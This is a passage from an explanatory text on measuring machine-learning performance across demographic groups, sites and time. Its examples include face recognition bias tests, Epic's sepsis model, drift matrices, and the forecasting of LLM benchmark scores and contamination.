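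The number of people is the sample size that matters here, because each volunteer appears in about ten searches and a face that resembles someone in the collection is likely to cause false positives repeatedly. If the 3,914 searches for absent people had been independent, the standard error of the 2.7% average would have been about 0.26 percentage points, rather than the 0.5 the laboratory reports.

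An error rate of zero needs a confidence interval too. When a test of n people produces no errors, a common approximation for the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 3/n. Zero false matches among 86 white men is therefore compatible with a true false match rate of up to about 3.5% for white men.

### Poor ranking or a wrong threshold

The algorithm may be worse at telling Black women apart, or it may just give them higher scores, and the table alone doesn't show which. Comparing the groups at similar hit rates instead of at the same threshold helps answer this. White women had a hit rate of 98.6% and a false positive rate of 0.1% at a threshold of 0.8, while Black women had rates of 98.0% and 1.2% at 0.85. Raising the threshold for Black women alone would thus remove most of the gap in false positives while losing few hits, so the shared threshold explains most of the gap. The algorithm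 may still be slightly worse at telling Black women apart, but the laboratory found that the differences at 0.85 were not statistically significant.

For models that predict risks, the equivalent check is to calculate AUROC within each group. *When the Past Misleads* (Yao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measures unfairness as the largest difference in AUROC between any two groups. A large difference means that the model ranks people less accurately in some groups than in others. Error rates can be very unequal even when the difference is small, because all groups usually share one threshold.

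A face search can't easily use a different threshold for each group because, as NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* explains, a system usually can't adjust itself to the person in the photograph. Raising the threshold to 0.9 for everyone eliminated the Cognitec algorithm's false positives, but it then found only 83% of Black men, compared with 99% of Asian men. This moved the largest gap between groups from false positives, which had affected Black women most, to missed matches, which affected Black men most.

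False positives mainly affect people in the police collection, who could become suspects. How often each group is affected also depends on whom the police search for. With a threshold of 0.7 and equal numbers of searches for every group, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates. When the National Physical Laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrest records, their share fell to 9%. Black women account for only about 1% of those arrests, so they were still heavily overrepresented.

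Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has updated its software several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office says that trained staff check every match, and it has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, on the same photographs, the new algorithm found every volunteer and produced no false positives over a wide range of thresholds. Outside that range, results differed between demographic groups. At a threshold strict enough to cut the overall hit rate to 95%, the algorithm found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women.

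A perfect result on clear photographs is weak evidence of accuracy on blurred ones. The test pictures were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas police often start from CCTV or doorbell footage. The police collection also has 19 million pictures, about 100 times as many as the 180,000 in the test. As long as false positives are rare, their number grows roughly in proportion to the size of the collection, so a threshold that produced none in the test might produce some in police searches. A test with real police images and a collection of realistic size would be more informative.

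### Newer face recognition results

Concern about these gaps grew after Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. These figures describe old products, and guessing sex is a different task from recognising an individual.

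NIST continuously tests face recognition algorithms. On 1 September 2026 it released its latest results for one-to-one comparisons, in which an algorithm checks whether two photographs show the same person. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Biometric Update, 2026) reports that disparities were largest for West Africans in 97.3% of the algorithms, for women in 98.8% and for people aged 65 or over in 98.2%. A few badly made products are unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern.

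NIST summarises the differences between groups in two ways. One is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 when all groups have the same error rate and approaches 1 when one group has nearly all the errors. The median algorithm in the September results had a Gini of 0.62, and the best had 0.25. The other measure divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all n groups' rates:

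$$\frac{\max_i e_i}{(e_1 e_2\cdots e_n)^{1/n}}$$

Neither measure shows which group has the highest error rate or what that rate is, and the second is undefined if any group has no errors, as was apparently the case for white men in the Cognitec test. Both measures are useful for sorting a long list of algorithms, but a buyer still needs the error rate for each group.

Even group error rates can mislead if the groups in the collection differ in size. In one of NIST's examples, an algorithm's false-positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. But the collection held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women, and a larger group offers more chances of a false match. If the false-positive rate is proportional to the number of women from the same region,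 equal numbers would change the ratios to about 60 for East Asian women and 50 for West African women. This rough calculation suggests that the algorithm was about as poor at telling West African women apart as it was at telling East Asian women apart.

Equipment can affect error rates as much as demographics do. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale* reports that a newer Idemia algorithm missed 0.13% of people when NIST compared visa photographs with pictures from border control. It missed 4.74% when the pictures came from self-service kiosks, where angle, lighting and pose vary more. An airport that plans to install kiosks would learn little from the 0.13% figure.

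The accuracy of live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, can vary with location. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of the same volunteers walking past police cameras in London. At a threshold that some police deployments have used, the hit rate varied significantly between locations and dates, from 84% on Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. It also ranged from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men, but that difference was not statistically significant. All the filming took place on bright, sunny days, so rain or darkness could have a larger effect.

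Face recognition errors can do serious harm, especially false positives. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after such errors.

### A fair model at one hospital may be unfair at another

A developer who finds a gap in error rates between groups may train the model to reduce it, but the gap can return when the model is used elsewhere. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 classifiers on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using several methods for closing such gaps. They compared error rates between groups, such as the share of ill patients a model missed, then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals.

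Models that were more accurate in Boston were usually more accurate elsewhere, but the fairest model in Boston was often not the fairest at another hospital. Models that encoded less information about age, race or sex from the X-rays tended to have smaller gaps between groups at other hospitals, which made this a better guide than fairness in Boston. A hospital that buys a model described as fair should therefore measure the gap again on its own patients.

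Later work suggests that some of the gap between groups of patients comes from how hospitals take and process the images. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical settings affected models' predictions of a patient's race. Adjusting for differences in these settings, without using demographic information, reduced a known gap in missed diagnoses.

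### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, and it built in a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis throughout their stay. Hospitals could switch the model on without first testing it on their own patients.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported from three sites.

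At the threshold studied, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%). Of the patients who triggered an alert, 12% had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight of them to find one case. The alerts identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

Epic replied that the threshold was hypothetical and low, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals should tune the model before using it. This is a reasonable objection to the number of alerts, but it doesn't explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would have missed even more patients.

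Other evaluations have also found weak performance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with an interval of 0.61 to 0.70. Chance could not explain 99.7% of the variation between sites, so the average is a poor forecast for any single hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside evaluations.

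Some of that range may come from the way researchers evaluate the model. It produces many predictions for each patient, and researchers often keep only the highest. Patients who stay longer have more chances to get a high score, and the highest may come after doctors have already begun to suspect sepsis and ordered tests. Evaluating every prediction separately instead measures how informative an alert is to a nurse at that moment. Two hospitals can compare their results only if they both evaluate by patient or both by prediction, and use the same definition of sepsis and cut-off time.

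Epic has since revised the model. In 2022 Casey Ross reported for the health news site STAT that the company had changed its definition of when sepsis begins and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which suggests that the new version ranks patients much better, although the studies of the two versions may not have scored them in the same way. Performance still varied considerably between institutions, and most alerts were still false. That can happen even with a high AUROC because sepsis is uncommon, as in the earlier screening example. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model locally and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

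### Learning the hospital or the background

A model can also score well by recognising where an example came from. Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 X-rays. Pneumonia affects 40% of the patients at the first and 5% at the second, and each hospital's machine prints a different mark in the corner of the image. A model that uses only the mark could give every patient from the first hospital the same high score and every patient from the second the same low score. Its AUROC would be 0.75 on the combined data but 0.5 within either hospital, because all the patients there get the same score.

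Calculating AUROC separately for each hospital would expose this shortcut, and so would testing the model at a third hospital. A random split can't expose it, as with the malware detectors' shortcuts.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) collected real examples of such shifts in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets. One contains photographs from camera traps, which take a picture when an animal walks past. The cameras don't move, so thousands of pictures share the same trees and rocks. If most pictures from one camera show impala, a model can learn to associate that background with impala, and the association may be wrong at another camera.

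In the benchmark, the standard model named the species correctly in 75.7% of new pictures from the cameras used in training and in 71.6% of pictures from other cameras. Macro-F1, which gives every species equal weight, fell much more, from 47.0% to 31.0%. Accuracy mostly reflects the common species, so the larger fall in macro-F1 suggests that performance fell most on rarer ones.

Another of the datasets contains small patches of tissue slides, which the model must classify as tumour or healthy. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, so the same tissue can have different colours. A standard model trained on slides from three hospitals correctly classified 93.2% of held-out patches from the same slides, but only 70.3% of patches from a new hospital. Accuracy at the new hospital also varied by several points when Koh and colleagues repeated the training with different random starting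 values, so a single training run could make one method look better than another by luck.

### Cattle a year later

A study of cows shows how changing both the group of animals and the year can affect a model's performance. Uka, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *When Multi-Sensor Fusion Fails to Generalize*, trained a model to tell whether a cow was lying or standing. A change in how long cows lie down can be an early sign of lameness or heat stress. The model used movement data from a collar, temperature and activity data from a stomach sensor, and readings from a nearby weather station. Observers recorded each cow's posture every minute.

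The training data came from nine days in the summer of 2024. The main results use the 72 animals that had both sensors. The last test used 43 other animals from the same herd, observed on three days in August 2025. The table gives macro-F1, here the average of the F1 scores for lying and standing.

| Test | Collar only | All sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Random minutes from 2024 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Groups of unseen animals, 2024 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
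| One unseen animal at a time, 2024 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Unseen animals, 2025 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

The random split was much too easy for the model with all the sensors. Cows tend to stay in one posture for a while, and the stomach sensor reported only every ten minutes and the weather station every fifteen. Neighbouring minutes therefore had the same readings and usually the same label, making them near-duplicates like those in the malware collections. The random split put some of them in training and others in the test set.

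Testing on unseen animals removed that leakage, but the extra sensors still seemed to help. Weather readings are the same for the whole herd, so a model can use them to infer the day and time. With only nine days of observations, it can then learn when the herd happened to be lying down. That information was useless or misleading in 2025, when adding the stomach sensor to the collar reduced the F1 for lying from 0.52 to 0.14. Uka and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell which year a reading came from. Its AUROC was 0.99 with all sensors and 0.69 with movement data alone, so the movement data had changed much less.

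The fall to 0.49 probably overstates the loss. With all sensors, the published F1 scores for 2025 were 0.86 for standing and 0.41 for lying, which average 0.64. The reported 0.49 may be lower because some cows never lay down while the observers watched. If such a cow's F1 for lying was counted as zero, its macro-F1 could not exceed 0.5 even if every prediction was right. The first two tests also pooled all the minutes, whereas the last two averaged the scores of individual animals.

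The F1 for lying fell from 0.81 on unseen animals in 2024 to 0.41 in 2025, which is still strong evidence that performance got worse. But we can't tell from the study how much of the drop came from the year itself. The 2025 data covered few days and may have been harder to classify. Fifty-two of the animals observed in 2025 were not new that year, and testing separately on those with 2024 data would have helped to distinguish a change of year from a change of animals.

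### Robotaxis in a power cut

Some changes in surroundings cause problems that testing a single machine would not reveal. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across a large part of the city, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. By the company's account, the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day. But so many cars asked for help at once that replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

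The outage caused a covariate shift, because dark junctions, normally a rare input, suddenly became common. A car that handled a dark junction well in testing could still get stuck if many other cars needed help at once. Waymo said the confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. Testers of a system that relies on human backup should therefore measure how often it requests help and simulate a day when every vehicle requests it at once.

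### Why a group does worse

A measured gap can have several causes, which call for different remedies. The training data may have included too few examples from the group. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives this as a possible reason why face recognition has higher false-positive rates for some groups, even with excellent photographs. A developer can check by training the model several times, adding more examples from the group each time and keeping the rest of the data fixed. If the group's error rate is still falling at the end, more examples will probably help.

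Sometimes the sensor produces worse images of one group than of others. According to NIST, poor photography is a major cause of missed matches. Bad lighting can leave dark skin underexposed or fair skin overexposed, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. More training data may not recover detail that the camera never recorded. The best check is to photograph the same people with different cameras, as the National Physical Laboratory did with its volunteers, and see whether the gap between groups changes.

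Noisy labels can create an apparent gap even when the model is equally good for both groups. Suppose a model's true error rate is e and a fraction r of the test labels are wrong. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the model's mistakes, the measured error rate for a yes-or-no label is

$$e(1-r)+(1-e)r.$$

If a model's true error rate is 5% in two groups, but 2% of the labels are wrong in the first and 10% in the second, its measured error rates will be 6.8% and 14%. The model will appear to do about twice as badly on the second group. Experts can check how much of the gap is real by relabeling a random sample from each group without seeing the model's predictions. Wrong labels in the training data are more serious because the model can learn the mistakes, and if the test labels contain the same mistakes, the test score won't show that it has.

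Finally, the correct answer for the same input may differ between groups. Yao and colleagues studied this in simulations and in 12 years of records from 23 American community colleges, using models that predicted which students would stay enrolled. Predictions became less fair when the relation between students' records and their outcomes changed more for some groups than for others. A tester can check for such a difference by comparing outcomes for people with similar inputs in different groups. A difference may also mean that the labels are noisier for one group or that an important input is missing, so those are worth checking first. If the relation does differ, adding more examples from the group may not be enough. A model with no input that distinguishes the groups must give both the same answer, so it can become more accurate for one only by becoming less accurate for the other.

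## Measuring how performance changes over time

The cattle study compared one summer with the next. Scores from two dates can show that a model got worse, but not how quickly or whether the decline will continue. Anyone deciding how long to keep a model in use needs scores from many dates and for models of different ages.

### A table of training dates and test dates

Holzinger and Colletti arrange such scores in a table that they call a temporal drift matrix. They divide the data into periods, train one model on everything up to the end of each period, and score every model on every period. The entry in row i and column j is

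$$M_{ij}=\text{performance on period } j \text{ of the model trained on data up to period } i.$$

On the diagonal, where i = j, the test examples are held-out ones from the newest period in the training data. The entries to the right of the diagonal are scores on data from after the training cutoff. Here is an invented example, with accuracy in per cent:

| Trained through | Tested on 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
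|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 90 | 88 | 80 | 70 | 68 |
| 2020 | | 90 | 82 | 71 | 69 |
| 2021 | | | 83 | 72 | 70 |
| 2022 | | | | 88 | 86 |
| 2023 | | | | | 88 |

Every column shows gradual decay, with older models scoring a point or two lower than newer ones. The 2021 data were hard in themselves, since even the model trained through 2021 scored only 83%. The data changed suddenly in 2022. Every model trained before that year dropped to about 70% and stayed there, while the model trained through 2022 scored 88%. The cause could be a new law, a new competitor or a new version of the database, but the table doesn't identify which.

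Seasonal changes only show up if performance is measured over periods shorter than a year. A model trained in spring may seem to decay until winter and then recover, so it is best to compare December with the previous December. In *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models in the Presence of Student Concept Drift*, Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by leaving June, July and August out of their data from an online learning platform, because summer students often differ greatly from those who use such platforms during the school year. Less than two years of data is not enough to tell a seasonal dip from lasting decay.

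On real tabular data, performance can change gradually or abruptly. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2022), in *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time*, simulated what would have happened if a hospital had trained a model at each date and kept using it. In American cancer-registry data, the AUROC for predicting whether lung cancer patients would survive five years jumped in 1983 and again in 1988, when the registries introduced new fields describing how far a cancer had spread. It fell in 2003, when they removed the second set of fields. Performance at predicting COVID-19 deaths in national data changed fairly smoothly. Splitting the data at random across all years hid these patterns and usually gave a higher AUROC than anyone could have achieved with a model deployed at the time.

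### Subtracting the difficulty of the data

The performance gap, which compares two entries in the same row, has two parts:

$$M_{ii}-M_{ij}=\underbrace{(M_{ii}-M_{jj})}_{\text{harder data}}+\underbrace{(M_{jj}-M_{ij})}_{\text{outdated model}}$$

In the invented table, the 2019 model's score falls 10 points by 2021, from 90% to 80%. The model trained through 2021 scores 83% on that year's data, so harder data account for seven of the 10 points and the older model's age for three. Retraining could recover only those three.

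*Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) gives a real example from Yearbook, a collection of American high-school portraits that models must label as male or female. Around 1970, one model's accuracy fell from about 99% on the period it was trained on to about 77% on later portraits. Iovine and colleagues divide a model's later accuracy by that of models trained on the later periods, and here the ratio was about 90%. This implies that the models trained on later portraits reached only about 86%, so roughly 13 of the 22 points lost came from harder portraits and nine from the model's age. The researchers attribute the added difficulty to students' increasingly varied appearance, which made male and female portraits harder to tell apart.

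Dividing an outdated model's accuracy by the attainable accuracy can make the model look better than it is. Guessing is right 50% of the time when there are two equally common classes, so if the attainable accuracy is 86%, a model that had learned nothing would still score 58% by this measure. Subtracting one accuracy from the other avoids this problem.

The ratio is still useful for setting a retraining schedule. Iovine and colleagues count how many years a model stays above a chosen fraction of the attainable accuracy. For land-use classification from satellite images, ordinary models stayed above 60% of the attainable accuracy for an average of 4.5 years. Few users would accept a threshold that low. The models could be followed for at most six years, so the average would probably be higher with a longer record.

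For a fair comparison, both models should be trained on equal amounts of data and tested on the same examples. In a table like Holzinger and Colletti's, later models have more training examples, so part of their advantage may come from the size of the training set. The comparison also requires labelled data from the test period, so it can only be made in retrospect.

In *Time Matters*, Liu, He and Huang (2024) cut the data from every period to the same size and repeated each experiment five times. When models assigned diagnosis codes to hospital notes, those trained and tested on different periods did significantly worse than those trained and tested on the same period in almost every pairing, whether the test data were older or newer than the training data. The same was true of models that found protein names in scientific text, although time may not be the reason, because the four "periods"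 were datasets from different competitions, including two from 2011 that covered different subjects. Models that answered biomedical questions did significantly worse only when the test questions were newer than the training data, perhaps because no earlier training data mentioned COVID-19.

### Wild-Time

Much of this research builds on *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of five datasets with six prediction tasks. *Wild-Time* tests models on each task mainly with one fixed time split. For portrait photographs, it trains models on pictures from before 1970 and tests them on later ones. For satellite images, the training data end in 2015 and the test data cover 2016 and 2017. For hospital patients, the training data cover 2008–2013 and the test data cover the years after.

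The table compares scores on held-out examples from the training years with average scores on later years. The last column gives the best score on later years from any of the 13 methods tested, including ordinary training. All scores are accuracies in per cent except for deaths in hospital, where the score is AUROC multiplied by 100.

| Task | Training years | Later years | Later years, best method |
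|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, from a yearbook portrait | 98.0 | 79.5 | 84.3 |
| Land use, from a satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 66.4 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
| News category, from a headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Research field, from a paper's title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.4 |

Yao and colleagues give an average drop of 20% in their abstract, and later papers repeat similar figures. The average fall in the table is 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting scores. Neither number is a good forecast for a new model, because Yao and colleagues accepted only datasets in which performance dropped substantially. They attribute the drops to distribution shift, but the analysis by Iovine and colleagues suggests that harder data explain some of the loss on the portraits.

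Several of the methods were designed for changing data. Some update the model one period at a time while limiting how much it forgets. Others look for patterns that hold in every time window, or average the model's weights from different points in training. None was consistently better than ordinary training. EWC, a method that limits forgetting, raised accuracy on paper titles from 45.9% to 50.4% but lowered it on satellite images from 54.1% to 44.0%. Even with the best method for each task, performance would have fallen by about eight points on average.

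### Which models lose the most

Holzinger and Colletti asked in July 2026 whether a neural network's design affects how quickly it becomes outdated. They built full drift matrices for the yearbook portraits, Amazon product reviews and scientific abstracts. They measured decay as the average of the diagonal minus the average of all entries to its right. This measure doesn't subtract the score of a model trained in the same period as the test data, so it includes changes in how difficult the data are.

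On the portraits, convolutional networks, which build up features from small patches of an image, were the most accurate at first but lost the most accuracy over time. Two of them fell from about 92.8% to 79.0%. Accuracy fell least, from 69.3% to 62.3%, for a small multilayer perceptron, a simple network with no built-in information about how pixels are arranged. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a network accurate in one period are often the first to become outdated. Their images of which parts of a portrait most influenced the networks are consistent with this, since convolutional networks trained on more years relied mainly on small details around the eyes.

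The perceptron was the steadiest model, but it was a poor choice because the convolutional networks were still 17 points more accurate on later years. Guessing would get about 50% right, and the convolutional networks kept 68% of their initial advantage over guessing, compared with 64% for the perceptron. A small decay may only mean that a model had little accuracy to lose. Someone choosing between models should compare their expected accuracy over the period of use, which reflects both their initial accuracy and its decay. Over very long gaps, however, the difference between designs disappeared, and every model was close to guessing.

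The results on reviews were similar. Recurrent networks, which read text word by word, predicted star ratings best in the training years. Their error rose the most afterwards but stayed slightly below that of simpler networks that ignored word order.

Performance decayed little on the scientific abstracts, which the models sorted into seven fields. AUROC started at 0.97 to 0.98 and fell by about 0.03 for every design trained on the task. One reason may be that all these networks received their text through RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. This gave a network "trained through 2005" indirect access to vocabulary from later years. A real system in 2005 could not have had that access, so the matrix may understate how much its performance would have decayed.

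Lee and colleagues found much larger differences between models that predict whether a student will answer the next exercise correctly. They drew ten equal-sized samples from each of five school years, trained each model on one sample, and tested it on data from the same year and every later year. The AUROC of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, an older method that estimates whether a student has mastered each skill, fell by only about 0.03 over four years. The AUROC of a neural network with 12.4 million parameters fell by about 0.17. That network took individual exercises as input instead of skills, so it had little information about new exercises. Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by removing rarely used problem sets, but it may still explain part of the drop.

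Their decay curves average all pairs of years with the same gap, which is common but can mislead. Five years of data include four pairs that are one year apart but only one pair that is four years apart. The last point on each curve therefore depends on models trained in 2019–20, when the pandemic closed schools, and tested in 2023–24. Testing models of every age on the same periods would be safer.

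### Sepsis models over a decade

Performance can decay far more than in any of these examples. *AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues), a collaboration between MIT researchers and Casey Ross of STAT, examines how the performance of sepsis models changes over time. The commercial models were not public, so the team built its own from the inputs that the companies Epic and Dascena were known to use, and the results therefore don't measure those companies' products. The team trained its models on intensive-care patients admitted to a Boston hospital in 2008–2010 and tested them on later patients there, which gives a single row of a drift matrix. The table shows AUROC, averaged over three runs.

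| Model | Random split of all years | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Epic inputs | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Neural network, Epic inputs without diagnosis codes | 0.783 | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression, Epic inputs | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression, Epic inputs without diagnosis codes | 0.669 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
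| Neural network, Dascena inputs | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Logistic regression, Dascena inputs | 0.731 | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

By 2017–2019, the neural network with Epic's inputs was barely better than guessing. Its AUROC on the random split was 0.787, which did not reveal this decline. Performance fell much less with Dascena's inputs, which were mostly vital signs such as heart rate and temperature.

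The neural network's sharp drop coincides with the hospital's switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes in October 2015. A model trained on the old codes couldn't use the new ones. Removing the codes raised the network's final AUROC from 0.525 to 0.671 and barely lowered its AUROC in the random split, so Yang and colleagues reasonably call the switch a major cause. It can't be the only one, because logistic regression's AUROC fell by 0.08 with or without the codes. The team also found that staff had begun to take fewer samples for infection tests early in a patient's stay. The definition of sepsis depends partly on when staff order those tests, so its average recorded start moved from nine hours after admission to 12.

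No model in the study was trained only on data from 2017–2019, so there is no baseline from the same period to compare with, and some of the loss may be due to harder cases. Results on the random split suggest that sepsis was still predictable on average, but those models were trained on more data, drawn from all the years.

### Web text, one year at a time

Language models learn from web pages written over many years, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one year. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (October 2026), Thomas and colleagues isolated it by training a separate model on each year's text. They used three large collections of web text, the longest covering 2013–2025. Every model had 411 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and trained on 8.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so later models had no advantage from extra data.

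They tested each model on text from every year in its collection. If L(s,t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the excess loss is

$$\Delta L(s,t)=L(s,t)-L(t,t).$$

A higher loss means the model predicts the next token less well. Subtracting L(t,t) removes the effect of the test year's difficulty, as subtracting from the diagonal entry does in a drift matrix.

In all three collections, excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the training and test years. Models also did worse when trained on an earlier year and tested on a later one than the reverse, probably because new pages still discuss old events but old pages can't mention events that haven't happened yet. Testing a model on data older than its training data will therefore probably underestimate how much performance will fall in deployment, although it is convenient because labelled examples already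 exist.

Only part of the change was in what people wrote. Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, expanded its coverage in 2017. The number of websites in each collection doubled or tripled, and the mix of topics changed more sharply than in any other year. The amount of text that seems to be machine-written also rose steeply after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The excess loss may be a different size in commercial models, which are much larger and train on many years of text at once.

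### Predicting the next score from old scores

A benchmark can become outdated even if the model never changes. Suppose a model scores 80%, 78%, 76% and 74% on questions from four successive years, and 72% on questions from the fifth. A benchmark would normally pool the first four years into a score of 77%, which overestimates the fifth-year score by five points. The fourth-year score alone would overestimate it by only two.

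Thomas and colleagues tested this idea on 12 datasets with dated items. The tasks included answering medical and financial questions, classifying patents and rating the severity of software vulnerabilities. They evaluated 13 openly available language models, then retested six of them in a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, for a total of 19 model configurations. For each configuration and dataset, they predicted the next period's score from earlier scores alone. The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of their methods. Exponential smoothing is an average that gives recent scores more weight, and Chronos-2 is a neural network made for forecasting.

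| Forecast based on | Error, next year | Error, next month |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all earlier scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Straight line through earlier scores | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Forecasting with the latest score instead of the historical mean reduced the yearly error by about a third. Chronos-2 was hardly better than this simple rule for yearly forecasts. The latest score did less well for monthly forecasts, probably because a single month has fewer test items and its score is noisier. Methods that combined several recent months were more accurate.

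Better forecasts also helped in choosing between models. One task was to identify a scientific paper's field from its title. Choosing the model with the highest historical mean meant using the same Llama model in all 11 years tested, although a Qwen model was the best in 10 of them, because results from before Qwen took the lead still dominated the average. Across all the datasets, yearly forecasts that took time into account roughly halved the number of choices that lowered accuracy by more than two points.

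But a more accurate forecast doesn't always lead to a better choice of model. With monthly data, the latest score was a better forecast than the historical mean but was worse at predicting which model would come first. When Thomas and colleagues removed the error that all the models shared, the latest score's advantage shrank from 20% to 3%. Most of the improvement had come from predicting whether the next month's items would be hard for every model, which doesn't help predict how the models will rank.

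These experiments are about the age of the test results, not of the models. Most test items were older than the models that answered them, so the results can't show how quickly a model loses accuracy after training ends.

### Old test items that the model has already seen

Contamination, a form of leakage, is easy to mistake for decay. It occurs when test items, often with their answers, appear in a model's training data. This inflates the model's score on those items, so its score is lower on items published after its training data end, even if the world has not changed.

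LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, records when each problem was released, so testers can avoid problems that were in a model's training data by using only those released after its training cutoff. A lower score on these than on older problems doesn't prove that the older ones were in the training data, because newer problems may also be harder.

Comparing models with different cutoffs can help separate the effect of contamination from that of harder problems. Suppose, with invented figures, that model A's training data end in June 2023 and model B's in June 2024. On problems from before June 2023, A solves 60% and B 65%. On problems from the following year, which only B could have seen, A solves 45% and B 63%. If the newer problems were just harder, both models should have dropped by a similar amount. A dropped by 15 points and B by two, so about 13 points of A's drop probably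 came from contamination. The estimate is stronger if B has a similar drop at its own cutoff while A does not.

This comparison assumes that B gained nothing else from its extra year of data, which is plausible for programming puzzles but not for questions about the news, where a model needs facts from newer text. Cutoff dates are also imprecise. Thomas and colleagues cite research showing that a model's knowledge is much more recent for some sources than for others, so it's safer to leave a margin of several months after the official date.

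Thomas and colleagues used LiveCodeBench to check whether contamination explained their forecasting results. They took the published scores of 28 models on 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. When they predicted the next month's score from the historical mean, the average error was 15.5 points. When they used only the latest score, it was 8.5 points, a reduction of 45%. They then repeated the analysis using only months after each model's training cutoff, for both the predicted scores and the earlier scores used to predict them. Using the latest score still reduced the error by 39%. So old results were worse predictors even without contamination, although the analysis doesn't measure how much contamination raised scores on older problems.

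### Models that stayed accurate

Some models barely decline, and scores can rise on newer data. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, released in 2026, did better on later items in StreamingQA, a set of questions about news articles. They did worse on later items in a task where they had to identify the paper cited in a scientific passage. Thomas and colleagues don't establish why the trends differ. The web may have more text about recent news. In the citation task, the models chose from all the papers cited in the same article, so longer reference lists would make it harder.

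The StreamingQA result is good evidence that newer items aren't always harder for a model. But its articles date from 2007 to 2020, long before GPT-5.6's release, so the result isn't evidence that GPT-5.6 will stay accurate. Testing whether its accuracy decays would require articles published after its training data end.

Models that predict which American students will graduate from high school provide a much better test. In *Non-Overlapping Leave Future Out Validation (NOLFO)*, Esbenshade, Vitale and Baker (2024) used records of about 740,000 students in 76 school districts. They trained models on students in ninth grade in 2006 and tested them on every later group of ninth-graders up to 2020.

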